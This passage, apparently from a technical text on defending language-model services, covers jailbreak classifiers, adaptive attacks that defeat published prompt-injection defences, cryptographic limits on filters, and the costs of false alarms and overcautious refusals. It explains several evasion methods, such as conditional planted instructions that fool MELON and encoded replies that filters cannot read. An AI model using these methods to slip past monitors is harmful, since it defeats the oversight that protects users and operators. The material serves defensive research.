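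The researchers trained two classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt and also blocks attempts to agree on a code for the reply. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the software stops the reply if this exceeds a threshold. Since the software cannot take back a decision to stop, what matters is the highest estimate so far:

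p(t) = max σ(z₁), σ(z₂), …, σ(zₜ)

Here z is the classifier's raw score after each token, and σ converts it into a probability. Training on this maximum from the start can be unstable, so the researchers first trained the classifier on each token's own probability and gradually switched to the maximum.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards. About 183 people took an active part, and the researchers estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

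None of the 113 reports they submitted met this standard for all ten questions, though nine met it for more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five. Many of the best reports exploited the grading instead of the filter, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms.

One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but the actual problem was that the software kept showing users up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. The classifier had flagged the reply correctly but, as with Manus, the system acted on the flag too late.

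The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers therefore built another system, covering only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, more examples of harmless requests and different thresholds. They tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from the training data, and the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. The system refused about 19 more conversations (0.38%) in a random sample of 5,000 and required 23.7% more computation than the model alone.

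These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the practical system would have withstood the human attackers. Those attackers tested only the prototype, which had room to be much stricter. The practical system was tested on automated attacks that were new to it, but nobody revised them after seeing how it responded.

Sharma and colleagues also argue that a filter can be useful even if it sometimes fails, because making a weapon takes many steps. They assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, based on the most successful attacker. If a process had ten steps and all of them required detailed answers, the attacker would get the complete instructions only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). The researchers call this model illustrative, and it assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others. Someone who finds a working jailbreak will use it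 again, so the real chance could be considerably higher.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction attacks and disguised replies could get past separate input and output classifiers, though these attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack that combined both methods and 49% under another. The large gap between these two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

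They therefore replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt. In tests by people paid to attack the systems, it had about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as the older design. A serious weakness was a jailbreak that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in sufficient detail. But the exchange classifier required 50% more computation, because a larger model checked every reply.

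To reduce computation, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front. It reads everything and sends suspicious exchanges to the larger one, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computation, so the operator can set a low threshold there and catch nearly all the attacks. The small classifier used about a third as much computation as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If checking everything with the large classifier takes 1 unit of computation, the two stages take about 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for most of this, so further savings are possible there.

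The final version uses a probe as the first stage. A probe that reads every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

Training the probe was harder, because the labels apply to a whole exchange and the probe has to give a score after every token. A harmful reply may begin with the same harmless sentence as an innocent one, and the probe should not learn to flag that sentence. The researchers first averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not cause an alarm. They then gave each position t a weight in training:

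wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄)

Here z̄ is the averaged score, and the sum covers all positions in the exchange. A position with a score of 2 gets about 400 times as much weight as one with a score of −4 (e⁶ ≈ 403). In a harmful exchange, the probe therefore learns mainly from the part that looks most harmful and can treat the harmless opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight, so the probe learns to avoid it.

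In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a language model trained as a classifier. The decision then depends on both raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Combining the probe and the classifier works better than using either alone, because they tend to make different mistakes. Combining two classifiers based on separate language models helped less, because their mistakes were more similar.

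| System | Computation compared with the older design | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

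The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a December 2025 trial in which the filter ran in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the new design. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones, and its clearest advantage is its lower computing cost.

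The evidence that the final system resists attack better than the older design is weaker. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses in the same number of attempts. If these occur at random, the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12% (e⁻³·⁷ × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12). The tests also used different questions and rewards, which makes the rates harder to compare.

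A bounty programme can also miss attacks that more determined people would find. The testers found no universal jailbreak for the version with a small and a large classifier, but experts outside the programme did find some, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

Google DeepMind has developed a filter that also starts with a probe and sends uncertain cases to a language model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that the filter reads only the prompt and uses one middle layer of the model instead of all layers. It is meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks, which are harder to filter. Previously known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried.

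### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against attackers who could revise their attacks. The developers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. Developers had usually tested their defences on a fixed collection of old attacks, or with a general attack program that was not adapted to the defence.

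In the automated attacks by Nasr and colleagues, a program repeatedly wrote a set of attack texts, tried them on the protected model, scored the results and used the best ones to write the next set. In one version, a language model suggested changes to the most successful texts. In another, the researchers used the scores to train the language model to write better attacks. They chose whichever method seemed most promising against each defence.

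| Defence | Method | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in the context | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective text found by automatic search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 100% |
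| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate filters | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

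Meta SecAlign is the model that did not follow the hidden instructions in the poisoning experiment described earlier. Only 2% of the prompt injections in a standard collection succeeded against it, but 96% of adaptive attacks did.

MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from a planted instruction. But an attacker who knows this can add a condition to the planted text, telling the model to ignore the instruction if it is only writing a summary. The model then doesn't make the call in the second run, so MELON finds no match.

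Three of the four filters in the study were small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary, so less is known about how it works. Many of the texts that got past the filters, such as the note about deleting a file, did not look harmful. PIGuard did somewhat better than the others but still let through most attacks. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either.

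More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break the defences by hand. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, 123 on filters at their strictest setting and 69 on MELON. In selected scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and people as a group succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

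### Why the tests reached different results

Nasr and colleagues did not test Anthropic's classifiers, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. The two studies also defined success differently. Nasr and colleagues counted an attack on an agent as successful if it caused one harmful action, while Anthropic looked for a single method that gave detailed answers to all eight or ten questions. By the looser standard, Anthropic's prototype failed many times. More than 30 of the 113 reports included a sufficiently detailed answer to the easiest question, and four included one to the hardest.

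The right definition depends on the threat. Someone trying to make a weapon may need many correct answers, so a filter that blocks most of them can prevent the harm. But a thief who wants a list of candidates needs only one email to succeed. A service that runs agents should therefore not expect the level of protection it might infer from Anthropic's figures.

The attackers also received different feedback. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters automatically, their program received each filter's confidence score as well as whether it had flagged the text. If a change in wording lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.90 and the filter blocks anything above 0.5, the attack still fails, but the attacker learns that the change helped and can build on it. Anthropic's bounty hunters knew how the prototype was designed and, for most of the programme, could resubmit once after learning which answers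 had met the standard, but they did not receive numerical scores. Most real attackers would get less feedback than either group, although participants in the human competition succeeded with limited information.

Nasr and colleagues also put no practical limit on the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. By their standard, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of GPUs is not secure. But an operator may install an emergency filter only to gain a few days while it retrains the main model. A filter that stops casual copying and forces a determined attacker to spend a day finding a new wording is useful for that purpose, even though it would fail their test.

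Finally, the filters had different tasks. Chemical and biological weapons are a recognisable subject, and a large classifier can learn which information about them is dangerous. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate. Prompt injections can concern any subject, and may be dangerous only because a stranger wrote them. A larger classifier might interpret such text better, but it would still need information about who wrote it and what the user wanted.

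### Limits that better training cannot remove

*LLM Censorship* argues that improving the filter cannot solve some of these problems. The paper distinguishes semantic censorship, which filters text by its meaning, from syntactic censorship, which filters text by its form. It concludes that semantic censorship of a model's replies is impossible because models follow instructions. A user can, for example, ask for the reply in a secret code and decode it later. Without the code, the forbidden reply may look like random letters to the filter.

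The paper also shows that semantic censorship can be undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case. For example, if the reply is itself a computer program, no filter can always tell whether that program will eventually produce something forbidden, because no general method can predict everything an arbitrary program will do. A filter could still be right about most programs that people actually request.

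*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering prompts and filtering replies both face serious computational barriers. The problem arises when a filter has less computing power than the model it protects, because an attacker can then send text that the model can decode but the filter cannot.

A time-lock puzzle illustrates how this is possible. The attacker encrypts a forbidden request with a key that takes a chosen number of steps, T, to calculate:

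key = 2^(2^T) mod N

N is the product of two large secret prime numbers, and "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. To recover the key, the reader starts with 2 and squares it T times, keeping only the remainder each time. There is no known shortcut without the two primes, and using more computers does not help much because each step needs the result of the previous one. The attacker knows the primes and can calculate the key quickly. If the filter can run at most one million steps per prompt and the model can run ten million, the attacker sets T to five million, so that the model can decrypt the request but the filter cannot.

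Blocking everything the filter cannot read would also stop users who send encrypted files or long technical codes for legitimate reasons. An attacker could also hide the puzzle in ordinary prose, for example by choosing between two synonyms to represent each 0 or 1.

The argument holds only if the puzzle has no shortcut and the model is able and willing to solve it. A language model would probably make mistakes if it did millions of calculations itself, but an agent can run a program to do them. Manus ran code to decode its email, although the encoding was far simpler than a time-lock puzzle. The argument shows only that such attacks can exist, not that they are common or that filters fail against ordinary ones.

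Each condition suggests a possible defence. An operator can give the filter as much computing power as the model, but small filters are attractive because they use less. The operator can also filter the text again after the agent has decoded it and before the agent acts on it. A third option is a probe that reads the model's activations. The theorem does not rule out a reliable probe, because it assumes that the filter has only black-box access and cannot see inside the model. It does not show that a reliable probe exists either, and attackers may learn to produce activations that a probe classifies as harmless.

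Restricting the form of a message avoids the need to judge its meaning. The scheduling agent described earlier accepts only a candidate's number and a date, so it cannot receive a paragraph of instructions in any language or code. A hijacked screening agent could still send the wrong date, or spell out a secret over hundreds of bookings. Sending a secret this way would require a recipient who knew how to decode the bookings, and each booking could carry only a few letters.

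## How many legitimate requests a filter blocks

A stricter filter catches more disguised attacks, but it also flags more legitimate requests. A large service receives so many legitimate requests that a filter with a false-positive rate well below 1% can still flag far more of them than attacks.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a service receives 10 million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its filter catches 95% of the attacks. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the filter flags 950 attacks and about 50,000 legitimate prompts, so about 1.9% of the flagged prompts are attacks. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it flags about 5,000 legitimate prompts, and about 16% of the flagged prompts are attacks.

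The general formula is

share of flags that are attacks = b·c / (b·c + (1 − b)·f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of all prompts that are attacks), c is the catch rate and f is the false-positive rate. When attacks are this rare, a higher catch rate barely raises the share of blocked prompts that are attacks. If the filter in the example caught every attack, that share would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%.

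In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a filter to detect prompt injections and calculated what share of its flags would be correct at different attack rates. If one prompt in ten is an attack, 89% of the flags are correct. For the same filter, this falls to 43% if one prompt in 100 is an attack and to 7% if one in 1,000 is.

Filters that look for hijacked agents have the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls after a session ends. One detector scored a hijacked session higher than a normal one 88% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

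*PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives a much higher base rate, estimating that roughly 8% of real-world queries to language models are malicious. At that rate, 94% of flags from the filter with a 0.5% false-positive rate would be correct. But that estimate covers all malicious queries, whereas an emergency filter targets one particular attack, which is usually much rarer.

An operator can raise the base rate by checking fewer things. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against deception, recommends limiting some checks to high-value decisions. The recruiting service could check only the agent's attempts to email people outside the company. A larger share of the flags would then probably be correct, but the filter would miss attacks that do damage in other ways.

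### False alarms over a whole session

A user who sends many prompts has many chances of a false alarm. If each legitimate prompt has the same chance f of a flag and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag in n prompts is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a session of 20 prompts has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095). At 0.05%, the chance is 1%. Agents are more likely to trigger one because a filter may check every step of their work. Even at the lower rate, an agent that takes 200 steps has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm.

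Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published tool in which a language model checks each of an agent's actions against the user's request. The tool flags the whole session if it flags any action, so each extra action adds a chance of a false alarm. If 2% of all sessions were hijacked and an open Llama model did the checking, only 9.6% of the flagged sessions would be hijacked ones.

In practice, errors are rarely independent, because someone who writes one prompt that the filter misjudges will probably write others like it. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 25% of prompts from 2% of users and none from everyone else. If all users send equally many prompts, the average false-positive rate is still 0.5%, but only about 2% of 20-prompt sessions contain a false alarm, instead of the 9.5% expected if errors were independent. The affected users get a false alarm in nearly every session,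 and about five per session on average. An operator therefore cannot tell from the average rate whether many people have an occasional problem or a few people can hardly use the service.

### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold for blocking a prompt depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that a prompt is an attack, C_block the cost of blocking a legitimate prompt and C_miss the cost of letting an attack through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block, and letting the prompt through has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper if

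(1 − p) × C_block < p × C_miss

which is the same as

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

Suppose a wrongful block costs £1 of a recruiter's time and a missed attack costs an average of £49, including the many attacks that fail. The service should then block a prompt if the chance that it is an attack is above 2%, which is £1 / (£1 + £49). In the earlier example, the filter with a 0.5% false-positive rate costs about £50,000 a day in wrongful blocks and prevents about £46,550 of damage, so the service would be slightly better off without it. The filter with a 0.05% rate prevents the same damage and costs about £5,000 a day in wrongful blocks.

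The classifier's score is usually not the probability p. Developers often train classifiers on roughly equal numbers of attacks and legitimate prompts, so the scores reflect a world in which half of all prompts are attacks. If the scores are accurate for such a mixture, the operator can adjust a score s for the real base rate b:

p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × b / (1 − b)

If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a score of 0.99 means about a 1% chance of an attack (99 × 1/9,999 ≈ 0.0099). Blocking becomes worthwhile at a 2% chance, which corresponds to a score of about 0.995.

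During an outbreak, the same score indicates a much higher chance of an attack. If people share a new jailbreak so widely that it makes up 1% of all prompts, a prompt that scores 0.99 has a 50% chance of being an attack, and the operator should block everything that scores above about 0.67. The cost of a missed attack may also rise, because a jailbreak that people share has usually worked before, while many other attempts fail. If this cost rises from £49 to £99, blocking becomes worthwhile at a 1% chance of an attack instead of 2%, so the operator should lower the score threshold further.

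By the same reasoning, the operator should raise the threshold again when the attack subsides. If the attack falls back to one prompt in 10,000 but the threshold stays at 0.67, a prompt that just exceeds it has about a 1 in 4,950 chance of being an attack. Blocking prompts with that score would cost the service almost £5,000 in wrongful blocks for every £49 of damage prevented. The operator should count blocked attempts when estimating how common the attack still is, since attackers who keep trying could succeed as soon as the threshold rises.

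The harm from a filter's mistakes is harder to estimate in practice than in this example, especially for rare disasters. Missing a request for help with a biological weapon could do so much more harm than blocking a legitimate request that even a tiny chance of an attack would justify blocking.

Scores can also change when the operator retrains the classifier. Shire and Kim trained the same filter five times, changing only the random seed, and each time chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the filters performed almost equally well. An operator who updates a classifier during an emergency therefore has to choose the threshold again.

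### Tests on harmless prompts with alarming words

Filters often mistake a word that is common in attacks for an attack. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) measures this with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts. Li and Liu first looked for words, such as "ignore", that ranked much higher by frequency in prompt injections than in ordinary prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words that were not typical of attacks. Finally, GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one of the remaining words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three, and people checked them.

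One filter wrongly flagged a programmer's question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code. Li and Liu found that the filter gave far too much weight to the word "ignore". They also tested filters on other harmless prompts and on real attacks.

| Filter | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
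| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o, asked to act as a filter | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard caught nearly every attack because it flagged nearly everything. Llama Guard 3 raised the fewest false alarms but missed most attacks, partly because its developers trained it to recognise harmful content in general.

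InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own filter. The published version of their paper, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gave it the name PIGuard, and it let through 71% of adaptive attacks in the tests described earlier. Its developers first trained a filter in the usual way and then tested it on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the filter flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences containing these tokens, which the developers added to the training data before retraining the filter from scratch. The share of NotInject prompts it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while its catch rate rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%.

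New attack examples can quickly make a filter overcautious. At an earlier step in the same work, the developers added injections in formats such as emails, tables and log files. The catch rate rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but the share of NotInject prompts flagged also rose, from 24.8% to 35.7%.

Even the improved filter flagged 14.3% of the other harmless prompts, far too many for most services. *PIGuard onnx*, a developer's page for a converted copy of the filter, recommends raising the threshold from the default of 0.5 to 0.9 because the default blocks too much harmless text.

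More recent guard models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one alarming word and 10.6% of those with three. Over the same range, Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5% and Llama Guard 4's from 0% to 2.7%, while ShieldGemma and the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. Each group has 113 prompts, so 3.5% is only four prompts, and small differences between the models may be due to chance.

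Results on other test sets are similar. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its filter flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which use words such as "kill" in innocent ways, as in killing a computer program. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard flagged 22 of 1,000 harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals, and 11 of 805 ordinary ones. Two other filters flagged fewer than 0.2% of these prompts overall, but let more attacks through.

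The main model, like the filter, can mistake a harmless request for a harmful one. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a request for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, but a monitor reading the model's activations flagged it as harmful. Gemma-3-12B refused the same request, and Qwen3-8B at first refused to write a plan to "assassinate procrastination". Removing the filter would not help users whose requests the main model refuses anyway.

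### Harmless questions about security

Filters are more likely to flag legitimate requests that discuss attacks. Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts or the behaviour of AI models from public collections of conversations and instructions. Their most accurate filter flagged 31% of the 872, compared with 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. It also flagged 48% of another 600 harmless prompts that they wrote to resemble attacks.

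Changing the threshold did not solve the problem, because the filter gave high scores to many legitimate prompts. In one training run, about a third of all 1,472 prompts scored at least 0.9. The researchers tried every threshold that kept the F1 score on the main test at 0.95 or higher. The best one still flagged 23% of the 872 prompts from public collections, on average over the five training runs.

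The researchers then added 419 harmless prompts about security to the training data. The false alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. A developer who tested the filter only on invented examples would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. PIGuard's improvement on NotInject may be misleading for the same reason, since GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test prompts and the extra training sentences.

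Shire and Kim also tested simple keyword rules. The rules caught only 3.5% of attacks and flagged almost no ordinary prompts, but they flagged 23% of the 1,472 harmless prompts about security. An emergency filter made of text patterns could therefore do well in a release test on ordinary traffic and still block many questions from people who investigate attacks.

### Why test results do not carry over to real traffic

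A filter's overall false-positive rate depends on what its users write about. If Shire and Kim's filter flagged 31.4% of harmless prompts about security and 1.2% of all others, its overall rate would be about 1.5% on a service where 1% of harmless prompts are about security, and about 7.2% where 20% are. Shire and Kim warn that their rates describe deliberately difficult prompts and do not predict the rate on any real service.

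Tests also contain far more attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of the paper's own jailbreak detector on 875 attacks and 2,400 harmless texts, so 27% were attacks. Such tests can measure the catch rate and the false-positive rate, but a much smaller share of flags will be correct on a service where attacks are rare.

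The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the harmless sessions used in the test. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, this share ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when the researchers changed only how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks. Detectors can also learn features specific to one test. One detector separated hijacked from normal sessions almost perfectly when the researchers trained and tested it on the same collection. No detector trained on a different collection did better than chance on those sessions.

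Most tests are also too small to measure the low rates that a large service needs. If a filter flags none of the 339 NotInject prompts, its true false-positive rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 0.88%, with 95% confidence (0.9912³³⁹ ≈ 0.05). A service handling 10 million prompts a day could then have up to 88,000 false alarms daily. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, an operator would need to test about 6,000 harmless prompts that resemble the service's real traffic and get no flags.

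Outside researchers usually cannot run such a test because, as Piet and colleagues note, privacy restrictions keep them from using providers' traffic. A provider can run the filter in the background without blocking anything, as Anthropic did when it measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. If attacks are rare, the share of all prompts that the filter flags is close to its false-positive rate, so the provider can estimate that rate without labelling any prompts. In the first example, the filter flags 0.51% of prompts and has a false-positive rate of 0.5%. People still have to read a sample of the flagged prompts to estimate how many are attacks.

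An operator can also adapt the filter to its own service. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) trained a filter on data that took the context of prompts into account. The filter missed fewer attacks and raised fewer false alarms on their tests, but they had used the same framework to generate both the tests and the training data.

### Unequal errors across subjects, professions and languages

A filter that nobody has poisoned can still make far more errors on one subject than on others. Shire and Kim tested a simple word-based filter on 250 harmless texts from each of four fields. It flagged 25% of the legal texts but only 1.2% of the financial texts, 0.4% of the computer code and none of the medical texts. A small neural filter also flagged 25% of the legal texts on average, but the rate varied widely between training runs. The legal texts came from European Court of Human Rights cases,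 so the rate may differ for the questions lawyers usually ask an assistant.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that another detector wrongly flagged general instructions most often, at rates between 2.9% and 6.1% depending on the model it monitored. It flagged no prompts about code or school mathematics, and its average false-positive rate over seven kinds of harmless prompt was below 1.5%.

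None of these tests recorded users' professions. The results by subject suggest that security researchers, and perhaps lawyers, would trigger filters more often than most people, but they do not show how much more often. Medical staff may still trigger filters for dangerous content, even though the word-based injection filter flagged no medical texts.

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, compared their own filter with 14 others on Russian prompts. The filters flagged between 1% and 9% of plainly written harmless prompts, and between 3% and 24% after the researchers changed the spelling or characters, for example by writing Russian in Latin letters. Their own filter's rate rose from 1.6% to 13%, and reached 26% for text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, an easy mistake for people who switch between Russian and English.

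The researchers changed the harmless prompts in these ways because attackers use the same changes to hide harmful ones. A filter that flags unusual spelling therefore also penalises people who write informally or make mistakes. All these prompts were in Russian, so the results do not show whether Russian speakers face more false alarms than English speakers. Oblakov and colleagues also used the same threshold for both languages. If a filter tends to score harmless prompts higher in one language, a shared threshold will block a larger share of them in that language, and an operator who mainly serves English speakers may not notice this in the overall false alarm rate.

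## Responses to a flagged prompt, from refusal to shutdown

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the service does after the flag. Logging the flag has almost no effect on the user, but suspending a recruiter's account can stop a day's work.

### Responses to a single request

Suppose a recruiter asks her agent to score a CV and email the result to a hiring manager, and the filter flags a passage in the CV.

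| Response | What a real attack can still do | What a wrongly flagged user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Log the request and continue | Everything it was going to do | Some privacy, if people read the log |
| Remove the suspicious passage | Work through any planted text that remains | Information, perhaps without noticing |
| Ask for confirmation | Succeed if the user approves | A few seconds, or hours if she is away |
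| Withhold tools | Distort the answer | The automated part of the task |
| Refuse | Nothing, until the attacker rewords it | The answer, and time spent rephrasing |
| Use a fallback | Whatever the weaker model can do | Some quality |
| Send to human review | Succeed if the reviewer misjudges it | Time and privacy |

If the filter misses the attack, none of these responses begins.

Logging lets the operator test a filter on real traffic and investigate attacks afterwards. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend recording prompts and replies, the documents the software retrieved, the arguments of each tool call, the user's approvals, the model version and the filter's output. Such a log can help the operator trace a suspicious email back to a particular CV. But it also contains personal data about candidates who never used the service, so the operator has to limit what is stored and who can read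 it.

Removing a passage works only if the filter finds the whole attack, which often did not happen in the poisoning experiment described earlier. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a more thorough version, in which the model first extracts only the facts it needs, such as job titles and dates, and then writes its answer from those extracts alone. A planted instruction survives only if it is copied into the extracts. However, a security specialist whose CV mentions prompt injection could lose her most relevant line and get a low score, and the recruiter would not know why.

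A request for confirmation helps only if the recruiter can judge the action, so the software should show her the recipient, the message and the passage that triggered the flag. She also has to be there to respond. If the agent is scoring 200 CVs overnight and stops for confirmation on the third, she will find almost all of them unscored in the morning.

To avoid this delay, the service can let the agent finish in a dry run, in which it drafts emails and bookings but the software does not send or book anything. The recruiter can then approve the drafts in one batch. Planted text cannot make the agent send anything during a dry run, but it can still raise a candidate's score.

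Refusal can leave a task half finished, for example when an agent has cancelled an interview but not yet booked the new one. An attacker who sees the refusal also learns that the filter recognised the prompt, which makes the next version easier to write.

Falling back to a weaker model works best when the danger comes from what the stronger model knows. The weaker model may be unable to help build a weapon, but it can still email a list of candidates to a stranger, and it may be easier to hijack. A service that uses a fallback against prompt injection should therefore also withhold tools from the weaker model. The next section describes Anthropic's fallback for Claude Fable 5.

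Human review takes a lot of labor at scale. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million prompts a day, a filter with a 0.5% false-positive rate flagged about 51,000 prompts. At two minutes each, reading them would take about 1,700 hours a day, which is the work of 212 people on eight-hour shifts. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, 25 people would be enough. Reviewers also see whatever the user wrote, which may include medical or legal details.

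An operator can use different responses at different thresholds. In the earlier example, a wrongful block cost £1 and a missed attack £49, so blocking was worthwhile above a 2% chance of an attack. Suppose that a confirmation request costs a legitimate user 5p of her time and that users stop half of the real attacks when asked. If p is the probability of an attack, the expected costs in pounds are

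allow: 49p

confirm: 0.05(1 − p) + 24.5p

refuse: 1 − p

Confirmation has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.2% and 3.7%, and refusal has the lowest above that. Offering confirmation therefore raises the threshold for refusal from 2% to 3.7%, so the service refuses fewer legitimate requests.

### Restrictions on sessions and accounts

Rate limits cap how many prompts or tool calls a session or account can make in a given time, which slows down attackers who need many attempts. Suppose an attacker needs 200 tries, the filter flags every failure, and the service locks an account for the rest of the day after ten flags. The attack would take 20 days with one account, but one day with 20.

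Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend limiting both short bursts and the total over a longer period. With only a limit of 20 emails a minute, a hijacked agent could still send 28,800 a day. When an agent exceeds a limit, the software can require approval for its actions instead of stopping it. Legitimate users also reach these limits, for example when 500 applications arrive on the closing date. A rate limit does not stop an attack that needs only one email.

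Suspension stops the whole account, so operators often want more evidence than a single flag. But repeated flags can be misleading when the filter's errors are concentrated among a few users. Suppose the service suspends anyone with three flags in a 20-prompt session. If the false-positive rate is 0.5% and errors are independent, it suspends legitimate users in only about 0.013% of their sessions. In the earlier example, the average rate was the same, but the errors came from 2% of users, whose prompts the filter wrongly flagged 25% of the time. The service would suspend those users in 91% of their sessions. Letting them appeal to a person who can read the flagged prompts would help, but it would give them somewhat less privacy.

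Suspending a user's account makes more sense for jailbreaks than for prompt injections, because a recruiter whose agent opens a CV containing injected instructions has done nothing wrong. Suspending her account protects her data for the moment, but the CV stays in the document store, where her colleagues can open it.

If the recruiting service sends all its traffic to the model provider through one account, the provider may suspend every recruiter because of one person's prompts. If the service passed on a separate identifier for each recruiter, the provider could restrict only the recruiter who sent them.

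### Quarantining an agent

Quarantine cuts off a session, account or agent that has come under suspicion. Stopping the model's replies is not enough, because programs it started and messages it queued can continue without it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the main steps, which for the recruiting agent would work as follows:

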